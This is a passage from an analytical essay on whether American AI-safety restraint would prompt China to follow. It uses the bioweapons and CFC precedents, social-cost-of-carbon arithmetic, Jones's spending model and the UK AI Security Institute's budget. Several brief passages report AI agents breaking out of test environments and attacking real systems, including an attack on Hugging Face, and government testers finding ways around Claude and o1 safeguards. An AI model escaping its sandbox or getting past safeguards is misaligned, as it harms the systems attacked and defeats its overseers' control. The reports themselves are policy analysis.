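The Soviet Union seemed to follow. In 1971 it dropped its demand that a treaty also cover chemical weapons, and in 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. It then secretly expanded its programme. From about 1973 it built Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that worked for the military, and tens of thousands of people eventually took part. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials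 blamed bad meat. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the programme had existed.

The Soviet Union may not have been exploiting American restraint, since it had worked on biological weapons long before 1969 and might have expanded the programme anyway. Many people in the programme also believed that the Americans were cheating. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false information about a secret American programme. If he was right, Nixon's example could hardly have persuaded Soviet leaders, because they had reason to think it was fake.

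The ozone layer is a happier case. Companies used chemicals called CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans around then, but the European Community agreed only to cut its use of CFCs in sprays by 30%. World production fell for a few years, then rose again as companies used more CFCs for other purposes. In September 1987, nine years after the American ban, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later agreed to stop using them altogether.

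Other events in those nine years also helped bring about the treaty. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. American producers feared that Congress would regulate them again while their European competitors carried on as before, so a treaty suited them. (Anthropic and OpenAI may have a similar motive when they ask for rules that bind every company.) The American ban did show that spray cans worked without CFCs, which made it harder for other countries to claim that they couldn't do without them.

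| | Biological weapons | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Could other countries check? | Hardly: the treaty provided for no routine inspections, and a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine factory | Yes: a few large companies made CFCs, and scientists could measure them in the air |
| What could a cheat gain? | A weapon that its enemies had given up | Some extra sales, at the risk of trade restrictions |
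| Was there a substitute? | Nuclear weapons, which both sides had | Cheaper propellants for spray cans, and later new refrigerants |

Having a substitute wasn't enough to make Soviet leaders give up biological weapons. They had a huge nuclear arsenal and expanded their biological programme anyway. With CFCs, being able to check for violations still helped decades after countries agreed to phase them out. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others soon traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell again.

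For AI, the answer probably depends on what kind of restraint the United States shows. Scott Alexander estimates that testing models before release costs a company little, so China would give up little by copying the practice. A pause costs far more, and a country that ignored it could gain a commercial and military advantage. Pauses are also hard to check. Tom Milton, whose company builds tools for verifying how AI chips are used, told 80,000 Hours that the two countries could verify a training pause next month only by shutting down data centres entirely. He estimates that about 50 engineers worldwide work on this problem. A pause therefore has more in common with giving up biological weapons. Testing rules are closer to the ban on CFC sprays, although outsiders can't measure how carefully a company tests its models as easily as they can measure gas in the air.

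### What has moved China so far

Julian Gewirtz, a historian who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, has ranked what might change Beijing's approach to AI safety. He puts China's own sense of its domestic risks first and domestic regulation in the United States second. He thinks regulation would be a "costly signal" that Washington takes the danger seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that the Communist Party's main concern is keeping power, so when Chinese officials warn of "extreme loss-of-control risks", they mean losing political control as well as control of AI systems.

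Gewirtz's ranking is an informed guess that nobody has tested, but it fits the findings of Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has traced ideas in Chinese AI rules back to the people who first proposed them. On a Center for Humane Technology podcast, he gave the example of China's rule on deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio made with AI. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, disliked the attention deepfakes were getting, so it published reports on the benefits of what it called "deep synthesis". Officials picked up the term, which became the title of the regulation and affected its content.

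Sheehan thinks Americans overestimate how far Xi Jinping personally directs AI policy. Senior leaders can stop an idea they dislike, but most of the details come from scholars, companies and ministries. So an American law could influence Chinese policy without impressing Xi, if a Chinese scholar or official read it and proposed something similar. That proposal would also have to compete with what companies such as Tencent want.

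The order of events gives some support to the idea that China copies American safety commitments. Seven American companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and Anthropic published its first safety framework that September. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that Z.ai was at first the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul pledge, and that the Chinese industry's own pledge came later. But coming later doesn't prove imitation, because ChatGPT's arrival could have prompted both sets of promises. If Chinese companies were copying, they copied little more than the promises, as Z.ai's missing safety framework shows.

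China moved first on binding rules. Its generative AI regulation took effect in August 2023, more than two years before California's SB 53, so China can't have been waiting for an American law.

Events in 2026 also count against the idea that China copies American restraint. Leading American companies weakened their promises to pause, and the White House accord was voluntary, yet Chinese officials issued guidance on AI agents in May and began drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Weak American commitments haven't made China lax, which also suggests that stricter American rules might not make it much stricter.

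American AI systems seem to have influenced Beijing more than American rules have. Gewirtz considers Anthropic's model Mythos the most significant influence on Beijing's thinking about AI risk over the past year or so, because it heightened an existing worry about American hacking. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for vigilance against models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. The Tribune doesn't link her remark to a particular incident, but her description closely matches the attack on Hugging Face.

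This makes the relaxing response more plausible than it first appears. If American companies had never built Mythos, or if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test environment, Chinese officials would have had less reason to worry about such systems. But fear of American models also makes them want stronger Chinese ones. Chen's answer included building up China's own technology, as well as tighter Party leadership and better monitoring. American restraint might therefore make China both less careful and less hurried, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

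A serious accident inside China would probably have more effect than anything Washington did. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks only such an accident could change Beijing's mind about letting companies publish their models' weights. But in the consultancy's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she takes Covid-19 as a sign that officials would keep outsiders from learning what had happened. The risk from China might then fall without other countries learning from the accident.

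### What the two governments say about slowing down

Both governments rejected Amodei's proposal of 12 September to slow AI development. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded two days later by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling on all parties to develop AI together. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the state newspaper China Daily described the American executives' calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and said that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

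Chinese officials' rejection of Amodei's essay is weaker evidence than it seems that China would not copy American restraint, because the essay combined restraint with continued export controls on China. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the state-run Global Times calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asks what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing if Washington kept restricting its access to computing power. Chinese officials might react differently to a law that bound only American companies.

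*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that the American attitude matters as much as the rules. If Washington reassured Beijing that it didn't mean to use AI to undermine the Party, Chinese leaders would have more room to take precautions. If they came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety or pool the industry's resources in one national champion. Brundage and Werner suggest that Washington could show good intentions by paying for work that helps everyone, such as repairing flaws in open-source software. This is plausible, but they give no example of such reassurance changing Chinese AI policy. Reassurance also conflicts with the export controls that protect the American lead.

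Beijing has its own reasons not to slow down. The Chinese government wants more than 70% of the country to be using AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Lee describes the Chinese debate as control versus speed and the American one as safety versus speed. Chinese officials worry most about AI weakening the Party's command over information and social order. Chen's essay began with the danger that fake videos of senior leaders could cause unrest. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen listed six main risks, including the threat to the regime. Lee's distinction suggests that China would be quicker to copy an American rule about keeping agents under control than one that delayed new models.

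President Trump fears that China would respond to American restraint by speeding up. The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026) reports his claim that limits on AI would let China overtake, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He softened his position in November, after his party's losses in the midterm elections, telling the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He has also argued that China has no guardrails, as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports. That is wrong, because China has binding rules, though they do little about catastrophic risk.

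An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes the belief that America can't regulate AI because China won't as one of two misguided assumptions behind American policy. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the claim that China wouldn't slow down if America did "complete BS". But the Chinese statements of September 2026 give him little support, and Trump's claim is untested because Washington hasn't slowed down.

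Public statements are also poor evidence of what either government would do, since both were preparing to negotiate. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Gewirtz expects a real change in Beijing to show up in its actions on computing power, such as bringing chips under central control or buying more of the Nvidia chips it has so far rationed.

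### The social cost of carbon

Climate economists have long argued about how much credit a country should take for other countries' responses. The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, that one extra ton of carbon dioxide causes. In 2017 the first Trump administration stopped counting damage outside the United States and gave more weight to near-term costs and benefits, which lowered the estimate from about $50 a ton to roughly $1 to $7.

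The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a ton of carbon dioxide causes $190 of damage worldwide. Suppose a tenth of that damage falls on Americans. A rule that costs $60 for each ton it cuts then brings Americans only $19 of benefit per ton, so a government that counts only its own citizens would reject it. But if each ton America cuts leads other countries to cut k tons, the benefit to Americans is $19 × (1 + k), which exceeds the $60 cost once k is above about 2.2.

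The answer depends on which estimate of k is right. Trevor Houser and Kate Larsen of the Rhodium Group, an American research firm, calculated in 2021 that other countries had pledged to cut between 6.1 and 6.8 tons for every ton the United States had pledged to cut. At those values of k, the rule is worth $135 to $148 a ton to Americans. But lower American demand makes fuel cheaper, so other countries may burn more of it, and factories may move abroad. If these effects add a fifth of a ton abroad for every ton cut at home, k is −0.2 and the benefit falls to about $15 a ton.

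The high figure is a doubtful measure of American influence, because it counts everything other countries promised as a result of American action. China and Europe had their own reasons to cut emissions, including dirty air and cheap solar panels. When the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, no other country followed. A good estimate of k would compare what other countries did with what they would have done anyway. The same comparison is needed for China's AI rules.

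With CFCs, the United States didn't need to know how other countries would respond, because the benefits of acting alone far exceeded the cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that, by the American government's own estimates, the cuts in the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans benefits of about $1.4 trillion if the United States made them alone and about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined. The cost was about $21 billion either way.

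How other countries respond also matters less for AI than for carbon, at least to the United States. America emits about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide but, on the rough estimate used here, accounts for two-thirds of the AI risk to its own citizens. In the first table, rules that halve home risk lower the total by 3.3 points if China ignores them and 4.9 points if China copies them, which makes them one and a half times as valuable. In the carbon example, the other countries' response makes the rule about seven times as valuable.

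China has more to gain from setting an example. If it halved the 3.4% risk from its own developers and American companies carried on as before, the total risk to Chinese citizens would fall by 1.6 points. If the Americans then halved theirs, the combined fall would be 4.9 points, about three times as much.

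## What does the home share do to a government's cost-benefit sum?

Spending $10 billion over a decade on AI safety would probably be worthwhile for the United States even if a reckless rival cancelled nine-tenths of the benefit. Preventing a catastrophe is worth so much that even a very small reduction in the risk would justify the spending. The rival matters more when the government is considering much larger sums or deciding how to divide the money.

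### What a tenth of a percentage point is worth

Shulman and Thornley use the same kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety, which puts a price on small reductions in people's chance of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, and that sum is called the value of a statistical life. Agencies estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The US transport department's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

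Suppose a set of policies cuts the risk of a global catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's chance of dying in one falls by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, the policies save at least 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

Cost-benefit analysis gives less weight to later benefits. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs now and gets the whole benefit in ten years. They discount at 7% a year, the highest rate American agencies are told to use, which leaves a benefit of $646 billion.

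The proposed policies would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go to pandemic measures, such as vaccines and monitoring waste water for new diseases. A footnote puts AI safety and governance at up to $10 billion, about 3% of the costs it lists.

The other assumptions are cautious too. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely than 0.1. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost. They also calculate the benefit if the government counts only people who are already alive. That group would receive about 80% of the life-years saved, so the cautious benefit falls from $646 billion to $517 billion, still more than the policies cost.

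### Adding the rival

Shulman and Thornley don't include a reckless rival, so the arithmetic below extends theirs and is not a published estimate. If cutting total risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then spending $10 billion breaks even when it cuts total risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 15 in a million.

Home risk has to fall twice as far to justify the same spending if the rival cancels half of the benefit, and ten times as far if the rival cancels nine-tenths.

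| Part of the benefit that the rival cancels | Fall in home risk that repays $10 billion | The same fall as a fraction of home risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0015 points | 0.2% |
| Half | 0.0031 points | 0.4% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.0155 points | 2.2% |

The last column uses Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century, or about 1% over a decade, and assumes that two-thirds of it comes from American developers. Home risk is then about 0.7 percentage points. Even in the bottom row, spending $10 billion has to remove only about one-fortieth of that home risk.

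A $100 billion programme would have to cut home risk by ten times as much. If the rival cancelled half of the benefit, the required cut would be about 4%, which seems achievable. If the rival cancelled nine-tenths, the required cut would be 22%, and a government could reasonably doubt that the programme would achieve it.

These figures leave out any lead that the spending gives up, which belongs on the cost side of the sum.

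### Would the money achieve that much?

Nobody has measured how much AI risk falls for each dollar spent. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk by asking the reader to imagine a very large number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They claim that their policies would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds. The AI spending alone would break even if it prevented a catastrophe in about one world in 65,000. If the rival cancelled nine-tenths of the benefit, the spending would have to prevent an American catastrophe in about one world in 6,500.

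This is a low bar. The thought experiment makes it easier to picture but provides no evidence that research grants clear it. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on how well leading developers' safety measures work in the long term.

Models of AI development give much larger effects. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies a company that can move computing power from its customers to safety research. The customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the extra research cuts it to 51%, and if it is 25%, to 14%. Either fall is thousands of times larger than the break-even figures above, though the cost is probably much more than $10 billion. But Gan took the starting risks and the effect of research from other people's judgements, and describes the results as a conditional scenario,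 which shows what follows if safety research works well.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there are only three ways to justify a probability, and that none works here. Insurers count past accidents, but there has never been an AI catastrophe, or anything much like one. Astronomers calculate the risk from asteroids using physics, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent forecasting record, put it at 0.38%.

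They add that a good track record wouldn't show who is right about rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of everything, and another is identical except that he never gives a figure below 1%. It would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Also, people who think AI might destroy the world are more likely to study the question, so the estimates of those who study it may be too high.

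The sum is much closer with the superforecasters' figure. A risk of 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% a decade, and American developers' two-thirds of that is about 0.03 points. To repay $10 billion, the spending would have to cut this home risk by 5% if there were no rival, by 10% if a rival cancelled half of the benefit, and by 48% if it cancelled nine-tenths. The required cuts are somewhat smaller in reality, because a catastrophe can kill five billion people without causing extinction. So how much the rival cancels could decide whether the spending is worthwhile for someone who thinks the risk is small, but it could hardly do so for someone who accepts Ord's figure.

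Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of these numbers deserves much confidence, but a government that refuses to use them still has to decide whether to spend the $10 billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point using the Challenger space shuttle. The engineers who warned against the launch also lacked a large set of past launches to go on, and NASA still had to choose. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has more force against policies that restrict people's freedom, such as a ban on publishing model weights. A democratic government owes people a justification they can accept for such policies, while paying for research doesn't need as strong a one.

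Others object that the sum leaves out the benefits lost by slowing AI down. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who thinks that regulating AI now to reduce existential risk would delay progress that brings "extraordinary benefits". He would wait until regulators know more. His objection applies to rules that slow AI down, but hardly to paying for tests and research, which would also help regulators learn more.

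### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much of its national income a country should spend on reducing AI risk. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a person who can spend income on consumption or on safety. The chance of extinction depends on how much each person spends, x:

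δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. N is the number of people, and α measures how quickly spending reduces the risk. As people spend more, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays the same.

In the main version, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable (φ = 0.5), and it arrives after ten years. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, so the risk would fall from 1% to 0.75%.

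The model doesn't include a rival, and Jones listed race dynamics among the open questions when he presented it in August 2025. But the formula can account for one. If American spending at home can't reduce the risk of catastrophe from a Chinese system, that risk belongs in the first term, (1 − φ)δ₀, together with any American risk that nobody knows how to remove. For example, if American spending can affect two-thirds of the total risk and remove half of that portion, φ is one-third.

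The table shows the best level of annual spending over ten years, as a share of GDP. The first row is Jones's main result, and the others come from solving his equation with a lower φ.

| Part of the total risk that spending at home can reach | φ | Best spending in the model |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (no rival) | 0.50 | 15.8% of GDP |
| Two-thirds | 0.33 | 11.5% |
| Half | 0.25 | 8.3% |
| One-third | 0.17 | 3.8% |
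| One-fifth | 0.10 | 0 |

The best level of spending falls faster than φ. When φ drops to a third of its original value, the best level drops to a quarter. Below a φ of about 0.12, the best level in the model is zero, because even the first dollar buys too little safety. China has a home share of perhaps a fifth, and its best level would be zero if it could pay only for safety at home.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including a φ from 0 to 1 and a starting risk from 0 to 2%. In the March 2025 version, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. An American government that can't reduce a third of the risk should leave out the runs with a high φ, which assume that spending can remove nearly all of it. Doing so would lower the average and make zero more common.

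These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each American 1.58 years of GDP per person, or about $136,000, and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 0.33% chance of death is worth about $33,000, so the spending costs four times what it gains. The model appears to include the safety bought by ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. With all ten years' cost included, the first dollar returns about 40 cents in the main version and 28 cents when spending cannot reduce a third of the risk. The best level of spending is then zero, with or without a rival.

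That would be a poor reason to spend nothing, because the assumption about how well spending works is a guess. It is extrapolated from the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion, down to the first dollar. On Jones's curve, $10 billion lowers the risk by only about 0.0001 points. The first $10 billion would pay for the most useful research and tests, so it would probably lower the risk by far more.

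Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about what safety spending achieves. They expect less than $400 billion to remove 0.1 percentage points of risk from three dangers combined, while on Jones's curve removing 0.1 points of AI risk alone would cost about $10 trillion, or 25 times as much. A rival that cancels half of the benefit would only double the cost of removing a given amount of risk. A government that wants a better estimate should therefore study what its spending achieves before it studies the rival's effect.

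In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones said he can't say exactly how much spending is right, but that it is far more than current spending. He suggested at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. In the August 2025 presentation, he called $100 billion a year easy to justify.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different doubt, about the starting risk, δ₀. It objects that work like Jones's assumes an AI system with the wrong goals will harm people, without asking what the system would gain from it. If such a system sometimes had reason to help people, δ₀ would be lower. In Jones's model, halving δ₀ has the same effect on the best level of spending as halving φ.

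### Where the next dollar should go

A government worried about foreign developers can spend money on home developers, on defences that work no matter who built the system, on sharing safety techniques with the rival, or on slowing the rival down. It should put each dollar where it most reduces the total risk to its citizens. Each extra dollar spent on one option usually reduces risk by less than the one before, so at some point another option becomes better. In the best division, the last dollar spent on each funded option reduces risk by the same amount, and an option gets nothing if even its first dollar would reduce risk by less than that.

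Suppose the government has $10 billion, and that quadrupling the money for any option doubles its effect. The first $1 billion spent on home developers would lower total risk by 0.002 points if there were no rival. The first $1 billion spent on either defences or passing techniques to the rival would lower it by 0.001 points. All these figures are invented. The next table shows the best way to divide the money for three levels of cancelled benefit.

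| Part of the benefit at home that the rival cancels | Home developers | Defences | Techniques for the rival | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion | 0.0077 points |
| Half | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion | 0.0055 points |
| Nine-tenths | $0.2 billion | $4.9 billion | $4.9 billion | 0.0045 points |

A government that ignored the rival would always use the division in the first row. It would lose only 6% of the possible reduction in risk if the rival cancelled half of the benefit, but 31% if the rival cancelled nine-tenths. A roughly correct division is therefore enough unless the two sides' failures nearly always coincide.

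Some defences would be worth paying for even without AI, an advantage the table leaves out. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate. Shulman and Thornley calculate that cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures would cost. Those measures would also protect against a pathogen designed with AI, at no extra cost.

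Narayanan and Kapoor also favour defences, which they call resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads the defences across society. Shulman and Thornley disagree with them about nearly everything to do with AI risk, but also want more spending of this kind. RAND argues that managing the risk well could help a country compete. As AI accidents and misuse become more common, the benefit a country gets from AI will depend on how much is left after paying for the damage.

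Passing techniques to the rival can be very cheap, since publishing an accident report costs almost nothing. But there are only so many useful reports to publish, and the money soon has to go to joint work, which can require sharing sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues point out that researchers who want to model AI attacks on a country's digital infrastructure may need detailed knowledge of it, which no government wants to give its rival.

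Slowing the rival through export controls costs the treasury little, but a cost-benefit analysis also includes the sales that companies such as Nvidia lose. The benefit is hard to estimate because controls may delay a catastrophe caused by Chinese AI without preventing it.

The government could instead persuade the rival to join it in stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing whether to race towards AI far more capable than people or to pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Whether a pause can last depends mainly on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be.

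In a simplified example, two equally capable states value winning safely at 1, losing safely at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, it is sure to be first but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. That is less than 0.5 when C is above about 2.3. Governments that think a catastrophe is at least that much worse than losing should prefer a joint pause, provided each can be sure the other has stopped.

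In that situation, funding ways to verify a pause could be extremely valuable. If either government puts C lower, inspectors can't make the pause attractive to that government. In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues find that a race is most likely when the two states are nearly equal, as America and China now roughly are. They cite polls and expert statements as evidence that people increasingly fear a catastrophe. A government could fund verification research before committing to any pause, which would be a cheap way to test whether a pause can be verified.

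### Buying safety abroad

Unless Google DeepMind counts as British, Britain has few leading AI developers, so its rules for domestic companies can remove little of the risk to its citizens. It can still pay to make foreign systems safer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does this by testing other countries' models. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the institute's work as studying what advanced AI can do and developing ways to reduce the risks.

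The institute is cheap by government standards. Britain's science ministry gave it £66 million for 2025/26 in the research plans it published in October 2025 (DSIT 2025). The plans then give it £60 million a year for the four years to 2029/30, or £240 million, to maintain its current operations. Britain's weather service gets six times as much under the same plans. The institute also runs a £5 million fund for outside researchers. The UK government says the fund will award up to £200,000 a project, which is enough for at least 25 projects.

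The same sum can be done for Britain, which has about 69 million people. British government analysts usually value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, far less than American agencies do. With the same discounting as before, cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points is worth about £39 billion to Britain. A fall of 0.0006 points would therefore repay the institute's £240 million. On Ord's estimate, that is about 1/1,700 of the AI risk over a decade. If the institute makes only American systems safer and Chinese developers cancel half of the benefit, the risk from American systems has to fall by 0.0012 points to repay the money.

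Whether the institute achieves this depends on access to unreleased models. British law doesn't oblige American companies to provide it, so the institute relies on their agreement. In late 2024, its staff and their American counterparts tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In September 2025, both companies said that the British and American institutes had found ways around their safeguards, and that the companies had made repairs. This is a direct case of a government reducing risk from companies it doesn't regulate. How much the tests added is less clear, because the companies' own testers might have found the same weaknesses a little later.

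The institute does not need such an agreement to test open-weight Chinese models such as Kimi K3. But testing reduces the risk only if the developer acts on the results or others use the warning to prepare. American companies have shown they will fix problems. They also do most of the world's advanced AI development, so Britain probably gets more for its money by testing their models.

Most of the benefit goes to other countries. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about five million people in expectation, of whom about 38,000 are British. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that this tempts every country to let others pay. The temptation is weak for Britain, because its own gain from a small cut covers the cost, but stronger for smaller countries. A country of five million people that built the same institute alone would need to cut the risk by about 0.0085 percentage points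 to get its money back, 14 times the cut Britain would need. It would do better to pay for a share of Britain's institute, and Shulman and Thornley argue that splitting the bill in this way can justify projects that no country could justify alone.
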